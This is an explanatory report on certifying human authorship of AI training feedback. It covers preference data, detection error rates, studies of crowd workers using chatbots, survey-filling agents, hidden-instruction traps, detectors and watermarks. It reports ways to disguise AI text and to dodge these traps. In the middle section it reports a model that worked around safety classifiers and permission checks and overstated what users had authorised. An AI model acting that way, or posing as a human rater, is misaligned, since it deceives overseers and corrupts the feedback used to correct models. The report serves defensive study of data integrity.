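# Certifying Human Authorship, and What Depends on It in Human Feedback and AI Oversight

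## What it means to certify that a person wrote something

Certification of human authorship means giving a third party good grounds to believe that a person, and not an AI system, produced a text or a judgement. Publishers, universities and journals have reasons to want it, and AI developers have a further one because they train and check their models partly on human opinion. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. If a developer's workers secretly use a chatbot to do such jobs, the developer unknowingly learns from the chatbot's judgements instead of theirs.

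Suppose a developer pays an annotator, a person who writes, rates or labels material for training or testing AI, to compare two chatbot answers to the same question. She has to say which is better and by how much, and explain why in a sentence or two. The answers are long, and this is her fortieth pair of the day. She pastes the task into a chatbot, asks which answer is better, and copies back its choice and explanation.

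### From one rating to a trained model

Her task closely resembles a real one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected over 40,000 such comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judge each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justify the score in 10 to 50 words. They may search the web, but NVIDIA forbids them to use language models. NVIDIA then keeps the three scores that agree most. If those three still differ too much, it discards the pair; otherwise, it averages them into one number.

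That filter catches an annotator who clicks at random, because her scores will differ from everyone else's. It is much less effective against copying. If three of four annotators paste the same pair into a chatbot and copy its scores, those scores will probably be close together, and the honest fourth annotator will look like the outlier. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed around this problem. Answers that workers get from language models with little effort tend to correlate strongly, sometimes more strongly than answers they reach by careful thought.

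Preference data are records of which answer a rater judged better. Developers rely on them because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. The developer uses many thousands of these records to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts the reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons, until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers.

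In the next step, which gives reinforcement learning from human feedback its name, the chatbot in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The reward model stands in for the raters on questions they never saw. Any preferences behind the copied score carry over into this training, including any bias a chatbot has towards answers in its own style.

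An annotator's written explanation can also be pasted from a chatbot and affect training. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 annotators whether AI agents' messages leaked private details, and collected their written reasons. During training, a language model was given those reasons when it scored new messages. In such a system, a pasted explanation would directly influence the reward, along with the pasted choice. A language model also checked every explanation for specificity, but a chatbot's fluent paragraph would probably pass that check.

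The annotator has produced hidden AI feedback, which is a rating that an AI made but the dataset records as a person's. Open AI feedback, which a developer requests from an AI and labels as such, is common. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert estimates that it costs under a cent per comparison, while human feedback costs one to ten dollars or more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with language models curate preference data better than people alone, particularly on tasks with checkable answers. The problem in the opening case is therefore more than an AI's involvement. The developer paid perhaps a hundred times the usual price of an AI rating, and the dataset misstates the rating's source, so people who later use the data can't allow for it.

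### Five things that "human-written" can mean

The statement that a person wrote something runs together at least five claims:

1. A person chose the words.
2. A person had the ideas.
3. A person made the judgement.
4. A real person submitted it.
5. A named person answers for it.

In the opening case, only the last two are true. A real annotator pressed the button and her name is on the contract, but the words, the reasons and the verdict came from the chatbot.

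Small changes to the story change which of the claims are true. Suppose she reads both answers, decides that the second is better because the first gets a date wrong, and asks a chatbot to put that into good English. The idea and the judgement are hers, but the words are not. A detector, meaning software that estimates from the text alone whether an AI wrote it, might well flag this honest rating. Suppose instead that she asks the chatbot which answer is better, believes it, and types the verdict in her own words. The words are then hers but the judgement is not, and the text gives the detector very little evidence of the chatbot's involvement. She could also ask the chatbot to list the faults in each answer and then weigh them herself, in which case the verdict is hers but the ideas behind it are the chatbot's.

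Submitting a rating and being responsible for it can just as easily occur separately. When someone votes on chatbot answers at a public website without logging in, a real person submits the vote, but no named person is responsible for it. An annotator who has an AI agent complete her queue overnight is still responsible under her contract for the ratings, even though no person submitted them.

Existing rules on AI use differ in which parts of the work must be a person's own. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had two policies for its 2026 peer reviewers. The more permissive one lets reviewers use a language model to polish a finished review, but forbids delegating "judgement and critique", which includes asking for an outline or for points to raise. The ideas and judgement must be the reviewer's own, but the wording need not be. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation,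 focuses first on the wording. It licenses a mark for books whose text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI writing, and its *Human Authored FAQ* accepts brainstorming with AI "only at a very high level". But a definition based only on wording is hard to keep to, and the FAQ also says that letting an AI develop plot and characters goes against the spirit of the mark, even if no AI-written sentence remains in the book.

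Total bans also leave room for some use of language models. The stricter ICML policy excuses inadvertent use in web search and spell-checkers, and NVIDIA encourages its annotators to use web search.

Which claim matters depends on what the developer will do with the material. A demonstration is a model answer that an annotator writes for an AI to imitate. Training copies the text itself, so both the words and the ideas matter. Lambert thinks AI-written text has largely replaced human writing for demonstrations. A developer who still pays for human demonstrations presumably wants something that AI text lacks, so a polished substitute would defeat the purpose.

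For preference ratings, the judgement must be a person's. Who worded the explanation matters little if only the score is used in training, but it matters more in a set-up like that of Tamber and colleagues, where the reasons contribute to the reward.

Evaluations also need human judgement, because they are meant to check a model against something outside it. Lambert notes that benchmarks still need human grounding even where AI judges do most of the scoring. If an evaluation reports what share of people prefer one model to another, each vote must also come from a different real person. Otherwise, one operator with many accounts can determine the ranking.

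When someone signs off a model for release, or permits an AI agent to take a risky action, a named person must answer for the decision. Under the American food and drug regulation *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, in the eCFR, a signed electronic record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* separates authorship from review and responsibility. An AI may write the code, but only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, and that human reviews the code and takes full responsibility for it.

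A signature does not guarantee that the signer exercised any judgement. A manager who signs whatever a chatbot recommends is responsible for the decision, even though the chatbot made it. An oversight signal is any human judgement used to steer, approve, test or stop an AI system, so the manager's approval provides no oversight signal.

### Certifying and accusing

Most public argument about AI writing concerns accusations, in which someone suspects a text, runs it through a detector and confronts the author. Certifying a text means finding that a person wrote it, so the characteristic error is approving AI writing rather than wrongly accusing a human author.

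When the penalty is severe, an accuser needs a method that makes wrongful accusations very unlikely, and ICML used one in 2026. In each submitted paper, the organisers hid an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then checked every flagged review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, came from reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model but did. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

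The same test is worth very little as a certificate of human authorship. Agarwal and colleagues say that it may catch only the most careless use, where a reviewer gives the file to a model and pastes in the result. A reviewer who knew about the trick could remove the instruction or edit the output, so an author can infer almost nothing about who wrote the review from the absence of the two phrases.

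Two error rates express the difference. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of human texts that a detector calls AI. The miss rate, m, is the share of AI texts that it does not call AI. The value of a verdict also depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of all submitted texts that an AI wrote. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a text is human once the detector has called it human:

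P(human | "human" verdict) = (1 − b)(1 − f) / [(1 − b)(1 − f) + b × m]

Above the line are the human texts that pass, and below it is everything that passes. The accuser's question has its own formula:

P(AI | "AI" verdict) = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b) × f]

The main risk for an accuser is (1 − b) × f, the share of texts that are human-written but flagged, while for a certifier it is b × m, the share that are AI-written but pass. Once f is small, reducing it further barely changes the probability that a passed text is human, because 1 − f is already close to one. A detector that passed every text would never accuse anyone falsely, but the probability that a passed text was human would still be 1 − b, the certifier's estimate before running the detector.

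A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a detector is reliable enough to judge an individual. The Reuters Institute reports that the detector Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy. It also quotes Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the digital outlet Indicator, who considers Pangram "pretty solid" at scale but is "extremely worried" about its use on individuals. A few errors across thousands of articles barely change the estimate of how much is AI-written, but a single error can be disastrous for a reporter whose job depends on the result.

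A certifier can tolerate more false positives than an accuser can, provided that a refusal does little harm. ProudlyHuman, an Australian company that labels work as human-made, tells unsuccessful applicants only that it could not confirm human authorship. Refusals by annotation platforms are rarely so harmless. A platform that withholds pay from everyone it can't certify is in effect accusing them, so it needs both error rates to be low.

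### Three kinds of submitter

A detector's miss rate depends on who is trying to get past it, and three kinds of submitter put very different demands on any method of certification.

A hurried annotator pastes in text from a language model and doesn't try to hide it. Zhang and colleagues call this a naive strategy, in which the worker reports her real opinion on some questions and copies a language model or answers at random on the rest. Futurism, relaying reporting by the magazine *Inc.*, describes spammers at the data company Scale AI who submitted so much AI-generated text that supervisors were advised to screen entries with a detector, ZeroGPT.

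An annotator motivated to hide chatbot use may retype the chatbot's answer, ask it to include a few spelling mistakes, or run the text through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. When annotators give only ratings, Zhang and colleagues consider elaborate strategies impractical and closer to malice than to laziness. They have a point, because a worker who forms a real opinion on each question and then blends it with a chatbot's saves no effort. Disguising text can be easy and effective. Mantzarlis found that the detector Pangram struggled with rhyme, repetition and archaic language. He then generated 588 AI texts with these features, and Pangram classified 86% of them as human.

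The third submitter is an AI system acting on its own under a human name. It might run an annotator's account, or report an approval that no person gave. Fear of losing a contract doesn't obviously restrain it, and it can work at a volume that no annotator could match. The Linux kernel documentation tries to prevent this with the instruction that an AI assistant "must never send anything itself". In a related problem, Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In some of these cases it overstated what the user had authorised, and so claimed approval that the user hadn't given. The workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

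In the certifier's formula, m is an average over everyone who submits AI text, weighted by how much each of them submits. A developer who measures m on freshly pasted chatbot text gets its value only for hurried annotators. The people and systems that raise the average most have reason to stay out of the developer's sample.

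## How often paid annotators hand their work to AI

The certifier's formula requires b, the share of submitted texts that an AI wrote. For paid online workers, published estimates of AI use run from under 1% to over 80%. Platforms differ widely, and so do definitions of AI use. Some studies count anyone who pastes in a chatbot's sentence, while others look for programs that fill in the whole survey.

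### The first estimates

A much-cited early figure comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), a very small study of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers condensed abstracts of medical papers into summaries of about 100 words, for $1 each. A chatbot can easily do this task, which people find tedious. Other workers had done it before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers also had summaries that were certainly written by people.

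The researchers trained a classifier on 128 of those old summaries, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries that they generated with ChatGPT. They built their own because general-purpose detectors did badly on this material (GPTZero caught six of ten ChatGPT summaries). The new classifier was right 99% of the time on examples held back from training. They then ran it on 46 new summaries. It rated 21 of them (46%) at least 50% likely to be AI-written and 15 (33%) at least 98% likely, which is where the published range of 33 to 46% comes from.

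The task page also logged keystrokes and pasting. The classifier did not use this log, so the researchers could check its labels against it. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting, and the classifier labeled all five human. In another 13 cases, a worker had pasted text but the summary shared little wording with the abstract, which suggests that the pasted text came from somewhere else. The classifier labeled ten of these synthetic. Both results support the classifier, but five typed summaries are a weak test. A classifier that mislabeled one human text in five would still label all five correctly about a third of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and 31% to 61% for the higher one.

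### Asking workers to stop, and getting in their way

The same group repeated the task a few weeks later on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for academic research. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimate that about a third of 161 workers used AI when nobody had told them anything about it. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers not to use AI, either directly or with a hint to summarise "in your own words". Some put an obstacle in the way, by showing the abstract as an image or by blocking copy and paste. The preprint, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each version:

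| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each cell holds only about 80 workers, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little. When the researchers pooled the cells, the direct request and both obstacles each reduced AI use by a statistically significant amount, but the hint did not. The best combinations cut AI use by a little under half, to roughly one summary in six.

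These measures also had drawbacks. A direct request lowered the share of essential keywords that workers kept in their summaries by 5.8%. The researchers point out that blocking paste removes one of the best signs of chatbot use. Requests may also make workers less willing to admit using AI. With no obstacle in place, a direct request cut admitted AI use from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate barely changed. Of the 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, for example because their summaries contained stray text from ChatGPT's web page, 11 admitted it.

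Workers can earn more per hour by using AI. A worker who takes four minutes to write a $1 summary earns $15 an hour, and if a chatbot halves the time, she earns $30. On Prolific, the workers who admitted using AI finished in about a fifth less time than the rest. Workers who use AI may also do better on quality checks. The summaries that the classifier labeled synthetic kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it labeled human. A client who pays bonuses for thorough summaries could therefore pay most of them to people who use chatbots.

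People also use AI for reasons other than money. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of research participants reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The most common reason, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, was needing help to express their thoughts. That reason probably matters more to annotators who write in a second language. It also makes the 34% hard to interpret, because the figure may include both people who polished their own opinion and people who had none. Someone who used a chatbot on one survey out of fifty could truthfully report doing so, so the figure doesn't measure the share of answers that an AI wrote.

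### The platform matters more than the task

By the summer of 2025, apparent AI use was much more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

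The researchers could not independently confirm who had used AI, and the second number probably includes some older kinds of fraud. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, but none of the Prolific participants, came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that those participants were working together.

Even if these two rates are only rough values of b, a certificate is much less reliable at the higher one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and misses 20% of AI texts. A text that passes has a 98% chance of being human if 8% of submissions are AI-written, but only a 49% chance if 83.7% are.

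Cruder measures give higher figures. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Many of the answers looked AI-written, and one included "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also copy and paste for other reasons, such as looking up a word, so 45% is better read as an upper limit on AI use.

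Xu and Malkin also tried the usual remedies. When they asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the flagged share fell from 8% to zero, but that is a drop from four people to none, which could easily be chance. Doubling the survey's length didn't increase AI use. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copy and paste and got worse data. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" or "traffic jam" to questions about data policy. Another 13.7% sent back no keystroke data, which suggests they had disabled the code that enforced the block.

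### What researchers notice, and what they do about it

Most people who buy crowd work don't run experiments like these. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had seen AI use in their data. That is a share of researchers and not of workers, and people who worry about the problem were probably likelier to respond. On the other hand, the 56 who saw nothing may not have looked. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had seen it. (Nine of the 155 said that they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

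The 44 relied mostly on impressions. Twenty-eight cited an AI-like writing style, and 28 cited unusually fast completion. Nineteen mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic, 14 mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers, 14 mentioned leftover formatting marks, and 13 mentioned a resemblance to chatbot output they already knew. In nine cases, workers told them. Only five used an automated detector, and the accuracy of detectors on short answers is doubtful.

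Fast completion is a less reliable sign of AI use than its popularity suggests. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no support to the idea that AI users finish early. Using AI may reduce a worker's effort but not the time taken, because the worker has to switch between windows, wait for a reply and trim it.

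Nearly all of the 44 researchers had expected AI use, and 31 had taken precautions. The most common were warnings and attention checks (questions that only a careless participant should get wrong). Ten researchers expected AI use but took no precautions, and half of them didn't know what to do.

The researchers handled suspicious answers in different ways, and some did more than one thing. Twenty-five threw the answers out, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six left them in the dataset unmarked. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers, seven withheld pay, and 13 took no action against workers. It is uncomfortable that pay depended on whether a paragraph sounded like a chatbot, since some of those workers may simply write that way. But the six datasets with unmarked AI text are the greater concern for anyone who later trains a model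 on them.

### Respondents with no person at the keyboard

The workers discussed so far were people using chatbots, but a program can also complete surveys without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, describes one he built. It reads a survey, passes each question to a language model along with an invented personal profile and a record of its earlier answers, and enters the replies in a human-like way. He ran it 300 times on each of 20 standard attention checks, and it made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also nearly always declined tasks meant to expose AI because few people can do them, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN.

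Attention checks were designed to catch bored people and simple scripts, and after this result, passing one is very weak evidence that a person answered. Most of Westwood's critics focused on a separate question, whether such programs are actually filling in surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he does not distinguish between people who get help from AI, agents that complete one survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate on a platform unsupervised for months. They argue that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also criticise him for withholding his code. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

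Survey firms responded similarly. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) accepts that undetected agents could bias results but argues that identity and consistency checks can keep them out. In Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an online-methods researcher called the danger "massively overstated".

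Prolific then funded its own study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, the tool had correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the results and that outsiders can't test the tool. Both objections are fair, but the second is more serious, because letting outsiders test the tool would have addressed the first.

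In October 2026, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reported a more open study. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that agents often failed and people almost never failed. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 8.6% to 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

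These results support the critics on the present scale of the problem, at least on the better platforms. The five tests caught every unassisted agent whose designer didn't know the tests, including agents running an extended version of Westwood's instructions. An agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise against them was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on each survey, which paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes where people took about eight. Using it on $1 surveys would therefore lose money. Expert annotation pays far more per task, and the cost of running a model keeps falling, so an agent like this may be profitable there.

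The tests were less reliable when a person helped the agent. They detected only two-thirds of these assisted runs with the commercial agent Atlas, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also warn that their tests may miss people who write their own answers with some AI help, which is the more common worry in annotation.

### Instructions that only an AI would follow

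Two of the five successful tests used hidden instructions, as ICML did with its peer reviewers. In a survey, a request for an unlikely answer, written in transparent or white text, can catch a program that reads the page's underlying text or a worker who copies the whole page into a chatbot. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, an experimental study with participants recruited online, ended with a request for general feedback and an invisible instruction to name hazelnut as one's favourite ice cream. The researchers excluded everyone who followed the hidden instruction.

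Such traps rarely catch people by mistake. In the platform comparison, adding a hidden instruction about which option to choose raised the share of participants flagged from 2.5% to 6% on Prolific, but only from 1.4% to 1.9% among the people tested in person. Adding another hidden instruction, about what to write, caught nobody new on any platform, which suggests that a near copy of a trap adds little once an agent has fallen for the first.

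Hidden instructions are also easy to avoid. A worker who photographs the screen or retypes the question gives the chatbot only what is visible. Rilla and colleagues warn that advanced agents may recognise the instructions and ignore them. Hidden instructions also stop working once their wording becomes known, so Zhang, Walatka and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

Other traps rely on chatbots' typical answers. Xu and Malkin asked participants what shape a red ball is. Of the people they already suspected of using AI, 80% said "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others said "round" or "a circle". They also asked whom participants would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, and only one other participant did. Such answers are clues at best, since people could also give them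 without using AI.

Asking for answers without AI may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to fill in their survey. Gemini refused every time. Claude completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys, but none of the 30 that asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed 21 ordinary surveys but only seven with that request, and in all seven it chose the option saying that it couldn't promise to avoid AI. This restraint comes from the companies that trained the agents, and a worker could run a different model with different instructions that might not show it.

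### The data that AI developers buy

Very little is publicly known about AI use in the text and ratings that leading developers buy. None of the studies above sampled contractors working through Scale AI, its platform Outlier, Surge or Mercor, which supply developers with people to write and rate training material. Futurism's report of spam at Scale AI is evidence that some contractors on such projects paste in AI text, but it doesn't show how often. NVIDIA's ban on language models doesn't show whether annotators complied. On Prolific, estimated AI use was still 24% when participants were simply asked not to use it.

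The rates found in surveys may not apply to paid annotators, whose working conditions differ in ways that could make AI use more or less likely. An annotator with a steady contract has more to lose than someone answering a $1 survey, and her employer can watch her work for months. But she may also face long, tiring comparisons in her second language, with access to a chatbot that is far better at them than the ones workers used in 2023. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk suggests that how a company recruits and checks its workers could matter more than all these differences, and outsiders mostly can't see how the labelling companies do this.

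The surveys also provide almost no evidence about ratings. Their main evidence is text, or the keystrokes and pasting that produced it. An annotator who asks a chatbot to judge two answers and then clicks a score leaves no text. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else, but couldn't tell whether a chatbot had picked those answers or the participants had clicked at random.

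## How AI-text detectors work and how accurate they are

Detectors need text, so they can check demonstrations and written explanations but not a score given without explanation. They have become much more accurate since 2023, and the best ones now almost never flag ordinary human prose as AI-written. It is less clear how much undisguised AI text they miss. Estimates range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent in English, and are far higher in some tests of other languages.

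### Predictability scores

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The same model can score a finished text, because it also gives a probability to each word that actually came next. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

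Here n is the number of words scored, and p is the probability the model assigned to word wᵢ given the words before it.

In the sentence "The weather today was cold and grey", a model might give "weather" a probability of 1% after "The", then give "today" 10%, "was" 50%, "cold" 5%, "and" 25% and "grey" 10%. The product of these probabilities is about one in 1.6 million. The perplexity is the sixth root of 1.6 million, or about 11, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 11 equally likely words. If the sentence ended in "sugary" instead of "grey", with a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity would be about 50.

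Chatbots mostly pick probable words, so early detectors treated predictable text, which has low perplexity, as a sign of AI. They also measured "burstiness", the variation in sentence length and structure. These detectors can mistake human writing for AI text because some people also write predictably. Science and Technology Daily's *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026) gives the examples of a scholar with a very strict style and a non-native speaker with limited English, and reports that some universities stopped or restricted their use of detectors.

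Perplexity can also make machine-written text look human. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a rabbit that audits banks, the story will contain words that would be improbable without that request. The detector is given only the story, so it calculates a high perplexity.

Binoculars, a detector that Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two language models. For each word in the text, it calculates the surprisal under the first model, −ln p(wᵢ), which is higher for less probable words. It also calculates the average surprisal of the second model's predictions for that position, −Σ q(w) ln p(w), where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the first and second models give to each possible word w. It averages both quantities over the text and divides the first by the second. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text.

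In the weather sentence, the surprise at "grey" is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If the second model gives "grey" and "wet" a 50% chance each, and the first model gives "wet" 40%, a surprise of 0.9, then the average surprise is 1.6. The ratio for this word is about 1.4, which points slightly towards a person. In the rabbit story, the second model is given the same strange opening, so it would also predict strange words. The average surprise therefore rises along with the surprise at the actual words, and the story's oddness alone no longer makes it look human.

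In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the detector Binoculars at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts. It caught 73% of the AI texts in RAID, a public English test set made mostly with models from around 2023, but only 15% of AI texts in other languages. It flagged only 34% of a set of English essays and scientific texts that people had written together with an AI.

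### Trained classifiers

Most commercial detectors instead learn from examples. Pangram starts with a large collection of human texts and has language models write a counterpart to each one, on the same subject and of similar length. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Without this pairing, a classifier trained on, say, human recipes and AI essays could score well just by recognising recipes.

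According to Pangram, this first round of training was enough for 99% accuracy but not for 99.999%. The company therefore runs the classifier over large archives of human writing, collects the texts it wrongly flags as AI-written, adds them to the training data and trains again. After several rounds, the classifier has been trained on many of the human texts that most resemble AI writing.

In *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?* (Wright, 2026), Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, says the company's software works by "accumulating hundreds of small, weak signals together" rather than by checking a list of telltale phrases. This probably makes it more accurate than a human reader with a checklist, but it also means that nobody can tell an annotator exactly why her text was flagged, so she has little to rebut.

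Classifiers also need retraining as new chatbots appear. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that for a few weeks its detector had classified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written. A certificate issued in those weeks would have been less reliable than expected from the published error rates.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that an AI's developer builds into its output. When the next word could equally well be "grey" or "overcast", a chatbot normally picks one with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that watermarking replaces this number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

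SynthID-Text runs a tournament to choose each word. In its simplest form, the model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities. Every possible word has a value of 0 or 1, set effectively at random by the key and the preceding words. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The full system draws more candidates and runs several rounds, each with a new set of values.

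Anyone with the key can repeat the coin tosses and count how many of the text's n words have a 1. In text written without the key, about half will. In watermarked text, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time if the two candidates were different words, because it has a 0 only when both candidates do. If the two draws produced the same word, there was no contest, and the chance stays at one half. So if the candidates differ with probability d, the expected share of 1s is 1/2 + d/4. A standard test then measures how far the count, k, is above one half:

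z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If d is 0.5, a watermarked passage of 200 words should contain about 125 words with a 1, which gives a z of 3.5. Unmarked text would reach that count about once in 4,000 passages. A 40-word passage with the same share would contain 25, which unmarked text reaches about once in 13 passages. Short explanations from annotators are therefore hard to test, although the extra rounds in the full system help. Factual statements and computer code also carry weak watermarks, because d is close to zero where only one word is right.

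A detected watermark is good evidence that someone used the AI, but not that the AI was the author. Anthropic notes that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. When Claude translates a person's writing, the whole translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Light proofreading may add too few of Claude's words for the test to detect the watermark.

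The absence of a watermark is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons its test can miss Claude's text, including heavy editing, paraphrasing and short length. The test also can't detect text from other companies' models, which use different keys or methods. Even if a certifier had every company's key, an annotator could still run a downloadable model that adds no watermark. For now, Anthropic offers the test only to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to selected businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output. A labelling company that wants to check its annotators isn't obviously eligible.

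Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so that grace period has just ended. Text generated before August needs no mark. A voluntary code of practice commits providers to methods of marking, and Anthropic says it has about 190 signatories. Anthropic applies its marks worldwide and has added them to models as old as Claude Opus 3.

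Article 50 also requires a visible label on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest. That rule applies only to published text, so it doesn't require an annotator to disclose that a chatbot wrote her explanation.

### Accuracy on undisguised text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran an independent comparison of three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and an open-source classifier from 2020 based on the language model RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They then had four language models each write a matching passage for every human one.

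A detector gives each text a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI. A lower threshold catches more AI text but flags more people. Jabarian and Imas therefore compared the detectors under "policy caps". A cap is the largest false-positive rate that the user will accept, and the researchers adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it. This table gives the share of AI passages that each detector then missed, with a range because the result depends on which model wrote them:

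| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (2020) | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

GPTZero's 100% miss rate makes it look worse than it is. It flagged 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. With each detector's threshold at the middle of its scale, GPTZero missed fewer passages than Pangram did for three of the four models. Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% at that setting but flagged none of the 1,992 human passages.

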